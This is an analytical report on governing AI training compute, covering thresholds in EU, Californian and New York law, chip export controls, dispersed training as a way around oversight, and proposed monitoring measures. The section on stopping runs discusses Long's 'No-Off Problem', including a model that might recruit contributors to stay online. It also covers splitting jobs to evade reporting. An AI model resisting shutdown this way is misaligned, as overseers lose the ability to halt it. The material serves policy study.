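The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster at the American threshold would reach this total in less than three days. The Act counts the compute used in training, not the size of any machine, so a model trained on a smaller cluster can also cross the threshold.

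The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. Unless that argument succeeds, it has to test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, including one that trained it elsewhere.

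The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

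Heim and colleagues counted only three or four models above the European threshold of 10²⁵ as of March 2024. Ansari criticises the threshold as static while frontier runs keep growing, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. The Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate a model that falls below it, for example because the model has many users, so a developer cannot escape the rules simply by staying under 10²⁵.

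The Commission's guidelines for smaller models treat 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. By compute alone, Covenant-72B is above this threshold and INTELLECT-1 is below it. Somebody who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 3,000 times what eight RTX 5090s can do in 100 days, so desktop fine-tuning is well outside the rules.

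California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. These developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

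New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The governor and the legislature later agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and gave it the same revenue threshold of $500 million. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

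Because of the revenue limit, the main duties in both states fall on big companies. A small company or volunteer project that trained a model above 10²⁶ operations would have few duties in California and fewer in New York. This is hypothetical at present, since Covenant-72B would have needed about 200 times as much compute to reach that level.

### Export controls on chips and gaming cards

American export controls are based on the speed of individual chips. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security created one control category for advanced chips and another for computers that contain them, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* explains. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip exceeded limits on both its calculating speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the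 A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and could be sold without a licence.

The same rule restricted exports for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer partly by volume, as a system capable of at least 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 32-bit precision (or half that at 64-bit) within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the size of a small warehouse. About 1,900 RTX 5090 gaming cards could reach that speed in one building, but they would not meet the definition if they were spread across 1,900 homes.

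The bureau closed the gap for chips with slower connections in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the new test ignored the connection between chips and used two other measures. The first is total processing performance, the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The second is this score divided by the chip's area, to stop companies from selling several small chips in place of a large one.

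An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 990 × 16, or about 15,800, which is above the main limit of 4,800. The rule uses whichever precision gives the highest score and ignores advertised speed gains from skipping zeros. An RTX 5090 performs 1,676 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so it scores about 6,700, which is also above the limit.

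The bureau applied looser rules to gaming cards than to data-centre chips. A card not designed or marketed for data centres needed no licence under this test if it scored below 4,800. An exporter could ship a higher-scoring card after notifying the bureau in advance, provided the bureau did not object.

Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products* (2023) lists the RTX 4090, then the top gaming card, among the products subject to the new requirements. The rule covered sales to China and many other countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, according to The FPS Review's *U.S. Blocks Export of Even More NVIDIA GPUs to China*. A few days later the government made the rule effective immediately for chips that scored at least 4,800 and were "designed or marketed for datacenters", which did not include the RTX 4090. The filing quoted in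 OC3D's *RTX 4090 Unbanned* only brought forward the date for data-centre chips, although the article treated the RTX 4090's omission as a reprieve.

Shipments of the L40S had to stop immediately, unlike those of the RTX 4090, although both products use the same basic GPU design. They were treated differently because Nvidia had made them for different markets, but buyers can use a gaming card for other work.

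Nvidia then made a slower card for China, the RTX 4090D. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* reports that a later clarification of the rules did not affect the card. In 2025 Nvidia made another slower card for China, the RTX 5090D, which scores about 4,750 based on its advertised speed. It later replaced the 5090D with a version that had 24 GB of memory instead of 32.

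The controls on data-centre chips have changed more since then. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued a much broader rule in January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the rule. In January 2026 the bureau began case-by-case review of licence applications to export Nvidia's H200, a more powerful data-centre chip than the H100, to China.

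The limit on gaming cards has the same weakness as the supercomputer controls of the 1990s, since buyers can link cards that each fall below it. It still makes a large cluster more expensive, because the buyer needs more cards and more electricity. It does not affect people in the United States, who can buy any number of RTX 5090s.

### Which rules depend on a large site

| Rule | What it counts | Who has the duty | Does it depend on one site? | Status in late 2026 |
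|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, models | Over 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological models | Companies | No | Revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second, over 100 gigabits per second | Any owner | Yes | Revoked January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, foreign cloud customers | Over 10²⁶ operations on a qualifying cluster | Cloud companies | Yes | Revoked January 2025 |
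| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers selling or releasing models in the EU | No | In force; the Commission can enforce it |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for some duties | Developers | No | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million | Large developers | No | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US chip export controls | Speed of each chip | Exporters | No, except for the supercomputer rule | In force, with changes |

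The thresholds now in force in Europe and California apply to the developer wherever its chips are. A company that trained a model across 23 linked data centres would have to add up the operations at all of them. It is less clear whether such rules work for a network of independent owners, because someone has to count as the developer.

In practice, these laws still depend on regulators knowing where the hardware is. Ansari points out that the European and American thresholds relied on developers to report their own compute, and neither government had an independent technical way to check. Regulators can do some checking at large sites. If a regulator knows that a company has run 100,000 H100s at one site for a month, it can calculate that the company could have trained a model with about 10²⁶ operations, and ask how the company used the chips.

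## The argument that dispersed training escapes these rules, 2024–2026

A regulator can only make that calculation for a site it knows about. Since 2024 several writers have argued that dispersed training, which spreads a run over distant sites with one owner or many, will hide large runs from regulators. Some welcome this and others fear it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes a way to train on consumer hardware, presents decentralised training as a direct attack on the computing bottleneck that makes AI governable. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) counts distributed training among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

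The argument needs five premises:

1. Oversight of training relies on large, visible sites.
2. Developers can train a large model without such a site.
3. They can gather enough hardware elsewhere.
4. The model loses little enough quality to be worth having.
5. Somebody who wants to avoid oversight would pay the extra cost.

Good evidence now shows that scattered machines can train a fairly large model, but there is much less evidence that anyone could gather enough of them to reach the thresholds in current law, or would have a reason to.

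### How far oversight depends on large sites

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made an early version of the argument in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* in the autumn of 2024. He already disliked compute thresholds because a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies as computing gets cheaper. If the government raises it, he argued, small models can soon do what large ones did before. By his account, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on some important tests 18 months after its release.

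American officials and legislators had proposed that data centres check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a large model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained such a rule. Dispersed training added a difficulty because, as Ball pointed out, customers can also learn from any such limit how much they can use at each facility without a check.

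His objection is strong against limits that apply to each facility separately, but weaker against the thresholds in Europe and California, which apply to the whole run wherever the chips are. A developer that spreads its run over many sites still has the same legal duties, but a regulator is less likely to notice if it ignores them.

How much this matters depends on how certain a government needs to be. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, considers a very strict system in which states would ban training above a threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres and check each other's compliance. Dispersed training is a serious threat to such a system because a single hidden run could defeat its purpose. But he concedes that comprehensive monitoring may not be directly relevant to systems based mainly on legal liability or company reports. The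 European, Californian and New York laws are closer to these. They mostly concern companies that sell their models openly, and they would still be useful if a few unreported runs took place elsewhere. Even Ball thought a threshold was fine for what he saw as the modest aim of President Biden's order, to get four leading companies to talk to the government.

### Whether scattered machines can do the training

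Ball acknowledged that nobody knew in 2024 whether a run could use data centres with different owners, whether it could mix different kinds of chip, or how many sites could take part. Later work has answered some of these questions. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both used machines from many owners, and Google has mixed two types of its own chips in one run. The number of sites is still an open question, since Covenant-72B used the work of at most 20 participants at a time.

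Epoch AI thinks engineers can solve the problems of unreliable machines and distrust between participants. It considers bandwidth a harder problem, but is optimistic because developers have not yet combined most of the known ways to reduce traffic. Its researcher Ege Erdil had earlier told Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Erdil was talking about ordinary computers, while the largest internet run so far depended on servers with eight data-centre chips each. Developers can therefore do without a single large site more easily than they can do without expensive hardware.

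### Whether anyone could gather enough hardware

Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, makes the boldest claim about hardware in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). He accepts that volunteers alone cannot match a large company, but argues that a network that pays its contributors could far exceed one. His example is Bitcoin, whose mining machines drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to have bought by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts, about a seventieth as much.

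Electricity is a misleading measure here because mining machines are cheap for the power they use. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, or roughly $2 billion per gigawatt. For a hypothetical 10-gigawatt AI cluster, it estimates about $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the servers, or $24 billion per gigawatt. At that price, a 17-gigawatt AI network would cost around $400 billion, and Bitcoin's $30 billion would buy only about 1.25 gigawatts. Long's seventyfold advantage therefore falls to rough equality with one large AI data centre.

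Such a network would also be hard to keep secret, because it would have to advertise for contributors, publish its software and pay thousands of strangers. A government might be unable to control the network, but it would almost certainly know about it. Secrecy is more plausible for one organisation that buys or rents all its hardware, but that organisation would not have contributors' chips to use.

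### Whether the loss of quality matters

Epoch AI roughly estimates that training on 10,000 copies of a model takes six times as much compute as centralised training to get the same result. If that is right, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on such a network would produce a model about as good as one from a centralised run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a law based on FLOP, it would still count as a run of 10²⁶, so thresholds are somewhat stricter for dispersed developers relative to what their models can do.

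The sixfold penalty also amounts to a delay. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, they would make up for the penalty in about 5 to 20 months. That delay is too long for a company competing to have the best model, but someone who wants one particular ability might accept it.

The loss may be larger than the developers' tests suggest. Kryś and colleagues mention independent tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the finished model it was trained from. They add that the cause may be a general problem with reinforcement learning rather than the use of scattered machines.

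### Who would accept the cost

Ball observes that nearly everybody in AI research would like dispersed training to improve. Most universities have a few hundred GPUs at best, and could pool them. Start-ups could borrow spare capacity. Chinese developers have a further reason to use whatever chips they have, because American export controls have left them short of advanced ones. Ball infers that progress is likely, and he has been right so far. But these groups want more computing power, and few of them have much to gain from hiding it. In California and New York, a developer with annual revenue below $500 million has few duties to avoid.

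The argument applies only to a developer with enough money for a very large run, a reason to conceal it, and no plan to sell the model openly in Europe, where the law would apply anyway. A government, or a company working for one, fits this description better than enthusiasts do. Rahman's modelling in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests that sites too small to be reported under proposed rules could together exceed existing training thresholds, though at a rising cost. Evasion is therefore possible in principle, and its likelihood depends on how strongly a developer wants to keep a model hidden.

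### The argument applied to a desktop cluster

The owner of a desktop GPU cluster escapes these rules without dispersing training, because legislators aimed the rules at much larger developers. Eight gaming cards are about 2,000 times too slow to reach the European threshold in 100 days.

Running other people's models on desktop computers is a more serious problem for regulators. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train may run on only a few. If such a model were dangerous, governments would have to monitor small clusters too, so he wants them to act before anyone trains it. He also thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a dangerous model. That would result from better algorithms, whether or not anyone ever trained a model over the internet.

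### The argument applied to a company's linked data centres

Dispersed training works best for a large company with its own fibre-optic cables, and it hides very little. Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run across 23 American sites shows both points. The model would train on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, the company could spend only 4.8 seconds on each:

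100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

A signal takes about 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre. Including the time to transmit the gradient, the exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5 percent of the training step. Nvidia has tried something similar on a smaller scale, training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

But the smallest of the 23 sites would use 300 megawatts, about as much as xAI's Colossus did in March 2025. The company would also need permits to lay cable across several states. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get the power, because long links add engineering work and points of failure.

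Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even counting all their sites. A government can track those companies' chip purchases rather than look for buildings. This is a good answer for pre-training, but reinforcement learning complicates it because the sites exchange less data and the company may need neither huge buildings nor new cables. Transformer raised this as an uncertainty, and INTELLECT-2 has since shown that hundreds of scattered machines can do much of the work. However, a company that trained this way would still have to buy or rent the chips, which would leave the same purchase records.

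A customer who rents computers from several cloud companies is harder to follow because each company sees only a modest job. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to keep each one below the reporting limit. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that someone could in theory present the training of BLOOM, an open language model, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. The calculation covers only the arithmetic. In practice, the jobs would have to synchronise over the internet, which reduces the model's quality, because otherwise they would produce 58 poor models. Low-communication methods have made this more practical. Kryś and colleagues don't know how likely anyone is to try it, and they think detection will be difficult unless cloud companies share information.

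### Who counts as the developer of a network's model

Current law places duties on the developer of a model. The EU's AI Act calls the developer the provider, roughly whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. California's SB 53 covers a person who trained a frontier model or initiated its training.

These definitions would probably work for every internet run so far. Prime Intellect, Covenant AI and Pluralis Research each designed a run, started it and put its own name on the result. The contributors supplied computing power. In the public runs, they often had no contract with the company and no say in the design. If one of these models had passed a threshold, the organiser would have been the obvious one to hold responsible.

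The definitions are hard to apply if nobody organises the training. Suppose 10,000 people trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP using software published by an anonymous programmer. Each would have contributed about 10²¹ FLOP, less than a quarter of what eight gaming cards can do in 100 days. Nobody would have trained a large model alone, and no single company would have put it on the market. A court might treat the contributors as a group acting together, hold whoever released the finished weights responsible, or find that nobody was the developer. No court seems to have considered the question yet.

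Even when a court can identify somebody, an order may achieve little. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, points out that the party a court can bind may not be the one that holds the system. One legal response is to act against a hub, a company that many others must go through. In the *Google Spain* case, a man complained that searches for his name still led to a newspaper notice published twelve years earlier. The EU's Court of Justice decided that a search engine can be required to remove such links even when the newspaper may lawfully keep the page online.

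Today's training networks have hubs as well. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage, and every machine in Pluralis-8B had to pass a gatekeeper program. An order to Cloudflare could have interrupted the Covenant run without anyone having to find the participants. *The Law of Stop* identifies a drawback in the search-engine case, which is that a private company has to make the judgement. Similarly, a storage company would have to decide which customers' files belonged to a prohibited training run.

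### Who could stop a run

Long considers the difficulty of shutting down the model the most important long-term risk of his own proposal, and calls it the "No-Off Problem". A few people can switch off a data centre. In his proposed network, the model is split among many paid contributors and keeps working as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts. Contributors earn money from the model's use, so they have less reason to leave as it becomes more capable. If some do leave, the income attracts others. A model that could influence people might even recruit new contributors itself.

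Long describes an emergency measure in which outsiders who considered a run dangerous could join it in large numbers and spoil the training with bad updates. This would be expensive and would work only while the network was poor at checking contributions. Better checks would protect the network against vandals, but also against an emergency shutdown. If the checks were nearly perfect, Long thinks physical disruption of communications might be the only option left.

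No network has reached this stage. Kryś and colleagues found no training system without at least one of two kinds of central control: a single server that combines the updates, or a single organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines. Some developers aim to remove both. Pluralis could have ended the Pluralis-8B run by switching off its own computers, because it supplied all the computers for the first and last stages of the pipeline. The run recovered when a large group of outside contributors left at once, so contributors would have had more trouble stopping it than Pluralis would.

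Anyone can download Covenant-72B, so closing the network that trained it would not affect existing copies. Long's design, by contrast, would prevent any participant from extracting the full weights, so the model would exist only inside the network and would disappear if the network did. In that respect, his scheme could leave governments with more control than an ordinary open release. Kryś and colleagues think governments could still restrict the use of openly released models, because serving a large model to many people takes specialised hardware, usually in data centres. Governments would lose that option if a network could also run models at scale on its members' machines.

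### Is AI too general to govern?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects governing AI through its hardware. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "AI" is only a label for many uses of a worldwide system of computers, networks, data and software. The summary of a later version, which The Living Library reproduces, concludes that governing AI would mean "total control of distributed computing". Mueller prefers rules for particular applications. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature.

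Mueller based his conclusion on five proposals, which he found together require control of all four parts of the system. But a government can do something useful with control of one part. The American reporting rules would have affected at most a few dozen owners of very large clusters, and applying them did not require supervising home computers. Mueller's objection is much stronger against a ban that must never fail. Barnett's plan includes tracking chip production, restricting research into distributed training and, if that research succeeds anyway, lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters. Each step extends control over more of ordinary computing, as Mueller predicts.

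Rules for applications suit a hospital or an employer that uses AI openly and can be held accountable, but they do little about a user who hides, or about a model that causes harm before anyone has put it to a regulated use. Most governments will probably want both these rules and rules that depend on hardware, and dispersed training weakens only the latter.

### The comparison with the 1990s

The export controls on supercomputers failed because they limited single machines, and buyers could link many machines that were each below the limit. Limits on individual chips or facilities now have the same weakness.

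Reaching a government computing threshold with consumer hardware takes far more machines now than it did in 2004. From 2002 to 2006 the American limit for countries such as China and Russia was 190,000 MTOPS. A new desktop computer in 2004 was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so 16 to 32 of them matched the limit on paper, and a university department could build that cluster in a spare room. Reaching the European training threshold in 100 days would take about 18,000 of today's best gaming cards, and matching the cluster threshold in President Biden's order would have taken about 480,000.

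The network is also a bigger obstacle than it was for a Beowulf cluster, whose machines sat in one room and could be connected with ordinary office equipment. The 18,000 gaming cards would need either a 10-megawatt building, the kind of site governments can find, or thousands of home connections, which are very slow for cards that calculate this fast.

Chip supply also favours today's governments. Factories in many countries made the parts for a Beowulf, while a handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. Gaming cards come from the same few factories, but a government that counted them there would soon lose track of them among millions of buyers. Production may also become less concentrated. Ansari notes that China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and that assessments of its progress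 range from generations behind to near parity with recent Western designs. He cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules backfire by speeding up the rival's own development. American computer companies made a similar argument in the 1990s.

In one way, AI is harder to control than supercomputers were. A licensing threshold for supercomputers had to be above what ordinary computers could do and below what military problems required. That range narrowed in the 1990s because ordinary computers got faster, while the military problems stayed much the same. With AI, better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any particular ability, so the range narrows from both ends. Setting a threshold is easier for a government that only wants to know about the most advanced models, because the compute used for those has grown about fivefold a year, much faster than gaming cards have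 improved.

As in the 1990s, a realistic aim for hardware controls may be to make a hidden run slower and more expensive. GAO complained that nobody had worked out how much delay the earlier controls caused or what that delay was worth. The same assessment for AI would have to weigh the sixfold cost of dispersal against the speed of algorithmic progress, both of which are very uncertain.

### Would decentralisation spread power?

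Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls decentralised training a "political technology". In *Import AI 439* (Clark 2026), he counts about five companies that can afford to train a competitive model in any six-month period, and perhaps ten in the coming years. Universities, independent groups and most governments are absent from his count, but by pooling their hardware they might train a model that none could train alone.

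Long adds that smaller countries would otherwise have to use models designed elsewhere, under rules made by governments their citizens did not elect. He thinks a shared network would let them own part of a model and influence its design. He thinks it would also reduce the race between companies, because cooperation would produce better models than competition. This depends on his claim that networks can gather more computing power than any company, which the cost of AI hardware makes doubtful.

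Contributing to a training run also gives people little power over it. Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributors, but one company, Covenant AI, chose the design and the data. Within weeks of announcing the model, Covenant AI left Bittensor, the network that had paid its contributors. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, spoke of "decentralisation theatre" and accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of exercising far more control than the public knew, including by suspending payments to Covenant AI's parts of the network. BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation. If Dare is right, the network was less democratic than advertised, and a regulator would have had someone to approach about stopping a run.

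Power can also concentrate gradually in a system that starts out open. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a study of organisations that run on blockchains, gives the internet as its main example. Anyone could publish on the early internet without permission, but a few large companies now control much of it. Control of training networks could easily become concentrated too, because the owners of the most hardware do most of the work and earn most of the rewards. As Kryś and colleagues point out, linked data centres also help the largest companies get around local power shortages, which strengthens their lead.

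Long's other arguments for lower risk rest on openness. In his proposed network, everyone would know the training data, the algorithms and any later changes. He believes this would eliminate the risk that a developer has secretly planted harmful behaviour in a model. This overstates the benefit, because a network open to strangers gives more people the chance to plant something. Covenant AI needed a program to check every update for this reason, and Macrocosmos faced deliberate attacks almost as soon as it opened a run to the public. A single company could also publish its data and methods without a network.

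Access to private data may be the most distinctive benefit. Kryś and colleagues mention conversations, data from cars and recordings from security cameras, which their owners are reluctant to hand to an AI company. With decentralised training, each owner could train a copy of the model on its own premises and share only the updates. Organisations in different countries could train a model together without sending data across borders. Private data can still leak, since researchers have reconstructed training examples from shared gradients. Keeping the data private also conflicts with Long's case for openness, because outsiders cannot inspect them.

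Organizations that know each other can run projects of this kind without relying on anonymous strangers. A group of hospitals, for example, could train a shared model under a written agreement, much as physics institutes share a computing grid. The agreement could specify who answers to the regulator and who can stop the run.

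## Proposals for overseeing dispersed hardware, 2024–2026

A group of hospitals that signs an agreement wants its regulator to know who is responsible. To oversee people who don't want the regulator to know, a government would have to track chips, money or staff. Researchers and legislators have proposed seven main ways to do this. Nearly all are meant for data-centre chips, and most would work badly on gaming cards or intrude on many people who have nothing to do with AI.

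| Measure | Does it exist? | Does it reach chips already sold? | Does it reach consumer cards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of owners and transfers | Not yet, but governments could start one soon | Only if owners declare them | It could, but officials would have to follow millions of small sales |
| Location check by signal delay | Nearly ready | Yes, if the chip has suitable security hardware | Not designed for them |
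| Time-limited licence | No | Mostly not | Only new cards built for it |
| Limit on links between chips | No | No | Only new cards built for it |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | In part | Yes, while a company rents them out | Only rented ones |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | The US Senate has passed a bill | Yes | In principle |
| On-site inspection | Yes | Yes | Only large collections, in practice |

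The judgements of readiness mostly follow Ansari, who rated 20 mechanisms of this kind.

### Registers and location checks

A register gives each chip a unique identity and records its owner and location from manufacture to destruction. States already account for nuclear material in a similar way. Fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make fairly advanced chips in 2023, so officials could record new chips at the factory. For older chips, they would need owners' declarations, backed by sales records.

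Registering data-centre chips would mean some paperwork for companies that already keep inventories. Registering gaming cards would require everyone who sold a used PC to report the buyer, much as car owners do, and the register would be out of date whenever people forgot.

A location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. This can show roughly which country a chip is in, which is enough for export controls, but it can't show whether the chip is in a data centre or a home.

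Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could respond to the servers' queries, so the method could work on some chips that have already been sold. The owner would have to keep the chip connected and let it report. That is a small demand on a cloud company, but a home user might reasonably object to having a graphics card report its location to a government.

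### Licences and link limits inside the chip

Under a time-limited licence, a chip would run at full speed only while it had a valid signed digital certificate, which a regulator would renew as long as the owner followed the rules. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence expired would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel has already sold a product that switches on processor features for a fee.

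Another design would put thousands of small locks on every chip, each controlling circuitry that the chip needs. A lock takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand locks would take up to 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The chip has room for them, but nobody has built a working version. One estimate is that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls inside the chip, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common.

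This measure would take the most control away from owners, who could lose the use of their cards because of a missed renewal, a fault at the regulator or a dispute between governments.

A link limit would leave each chip at full speed but restrict how fast it exchanges data with chips outside an approved group. One proposal, from a consultation by the Bureau of Industry and Security, set the limit at 1 GB per second. No chips have such a limit today, and Ansari rates it as speculative. Home connections are already more than a hundred times slower than the proposed limit, so it would affect large clusters but not volunteer networks.

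Its effect on a desktop GPU cluster would depend on whether the group included all the cards in one computer. If it did not, the eight RTX 5090s in the earlier example would need about 42 seconds instead of four to average their gradients. Each training step takes nearly five minutes, so the owner could still train the same model, but somewhat more slowly.

### Customer checks, whistleblowers and inspections

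Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Under a customer check, they would also confirm who the customer is, who owns the business and what the computing is for. They could do this without looking at anyone's data or code, and only for customers whose use approached a set number of chip-hours, which would exempt small users such as a student renting one GPU for a weekend.

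The United States has begun to regulate rented computing through licensing. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. Companies need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to firms headquartered in China and some other countries. An operator may also need a licence to start using chips it already has to serve such a firm. Overseas data centres therefore have to know who their large customers are. Owners of gaming cards would face such checks only if they rented out their cards through a service such as Salad, which would presumably do the checking.

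Rewards for whistleblowers need no new technology and can cover hardware of any age. They work best in organisations where many people know what the machines are used for, and are less useful for detecting a hobbyist with eight GPUs, who has no colleagues to report the work.

Inspectors can visit a site, count the chips and compare them with the owner's records. Ansari rates this as possible today, although visits take a lot of labour and show only what is there at the time. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. It would take 18,000 gaming cards 100 days to reach the European threshold. If each card were in a different private home, inspectors would have about 25 times as many places to visit as there are monitored nuclear facilities.

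### A treaty that starts at 16 H100s

The strictest detailed plan is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), including Barnett, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods. Their treaty would stop the development of such AI, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

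The draft divides training runs by size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer has to submit its code and data and use only approved techniques. Inspectors representing the United States and China have to be at the training site and agree in writing before the run starts.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. For further training of models that already exist when the treaty begins, the ban starts at 10²³.

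The ban would start at a tenth of the compute at which the EU's duties begin, and it would have covered DeepSeek-V3. Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B would have needed approval.

One proposal would give countries 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s and put it in a declared, monitored facility. They would register the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register every 90 days. Moving a registered chip would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified that it had been destroyed.

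Smaller groups of chips could stay where they were, unregistered. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 partly because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴. They also doubt that governments could find much smaller groups. They think finding 10,000 chips in one place is probably easy, but finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

### The registration limit in gaming cards

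Scher and colleagues expect the limit to affect few hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Gaming cards reach the limit for much less money. The draft sets thresholds for both speed and memory, and a group of chips that exceeds either one is over the limit. It gives two measures of speed, the 16-bit rate and the total processing performance that American export controls use.

| Measure | 16 H100s | One RTX 5090 | Cards needed to pass the limit |
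|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 15,824 trillion FLOP/s | About 210 trillion FLOP/s | 76 |
| Total processing performance | 253,184 | About 6,700 | 38 |
| Memory | 1,280 GB | 32 GB | 41 |

The limit is therefore about 40 RTX 5090s. At the lowest American price in late 2026, they would cost about $156,000, less than a third of the price of the H100s. They would draw up to 23 kilowatts, too much for almost any home. An owner of eight cards is well below the limit and would need more than seven months of continuous training to reach even the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring begins. Fine-tuning on a desktop would almost never approach that amount.

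The limit would affect universities much sooner. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building would put them over it. Most universities with a shared GPU cluster would have to declare the cluster. If the treaty counted memory that a chip shares with the processor, a teaching laboratory could also exceed the limit with computers that are slow at training. Eleven DGX Sparks, for example, have 1,408 GB between them and cost about $44,000 at their launch price.

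The treaty would also affect people who don't train AI. Its definition of an AI chip can include hardware made for other purposes, and chips in one place are counted together. Fourteen workstations with an RTX PRO 6000 each would have enough memory to exceed the limit, so a small animation studio might have to register. Scher and colleagues suggest that owners of small clusters could move the chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. This might suit a university, but it would be a nuisance for artists who need the card to run their own screens. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex, which could exempt such uses.

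Public training runs over the internet would be the hardest to fit under the treaty. It also counts computers as one cluster if their owners link them to work on the same job, wherever they are. Pluralis-8B had about 60 contributors at a time, most of them with gaming or workstation cards, so it would almost certainly have been over the limit. The treaty would also have required inspectors at the training site, but the run had no single site. The treaty would in effect end runs like this unless the contributors moved their cards into a monitored building.

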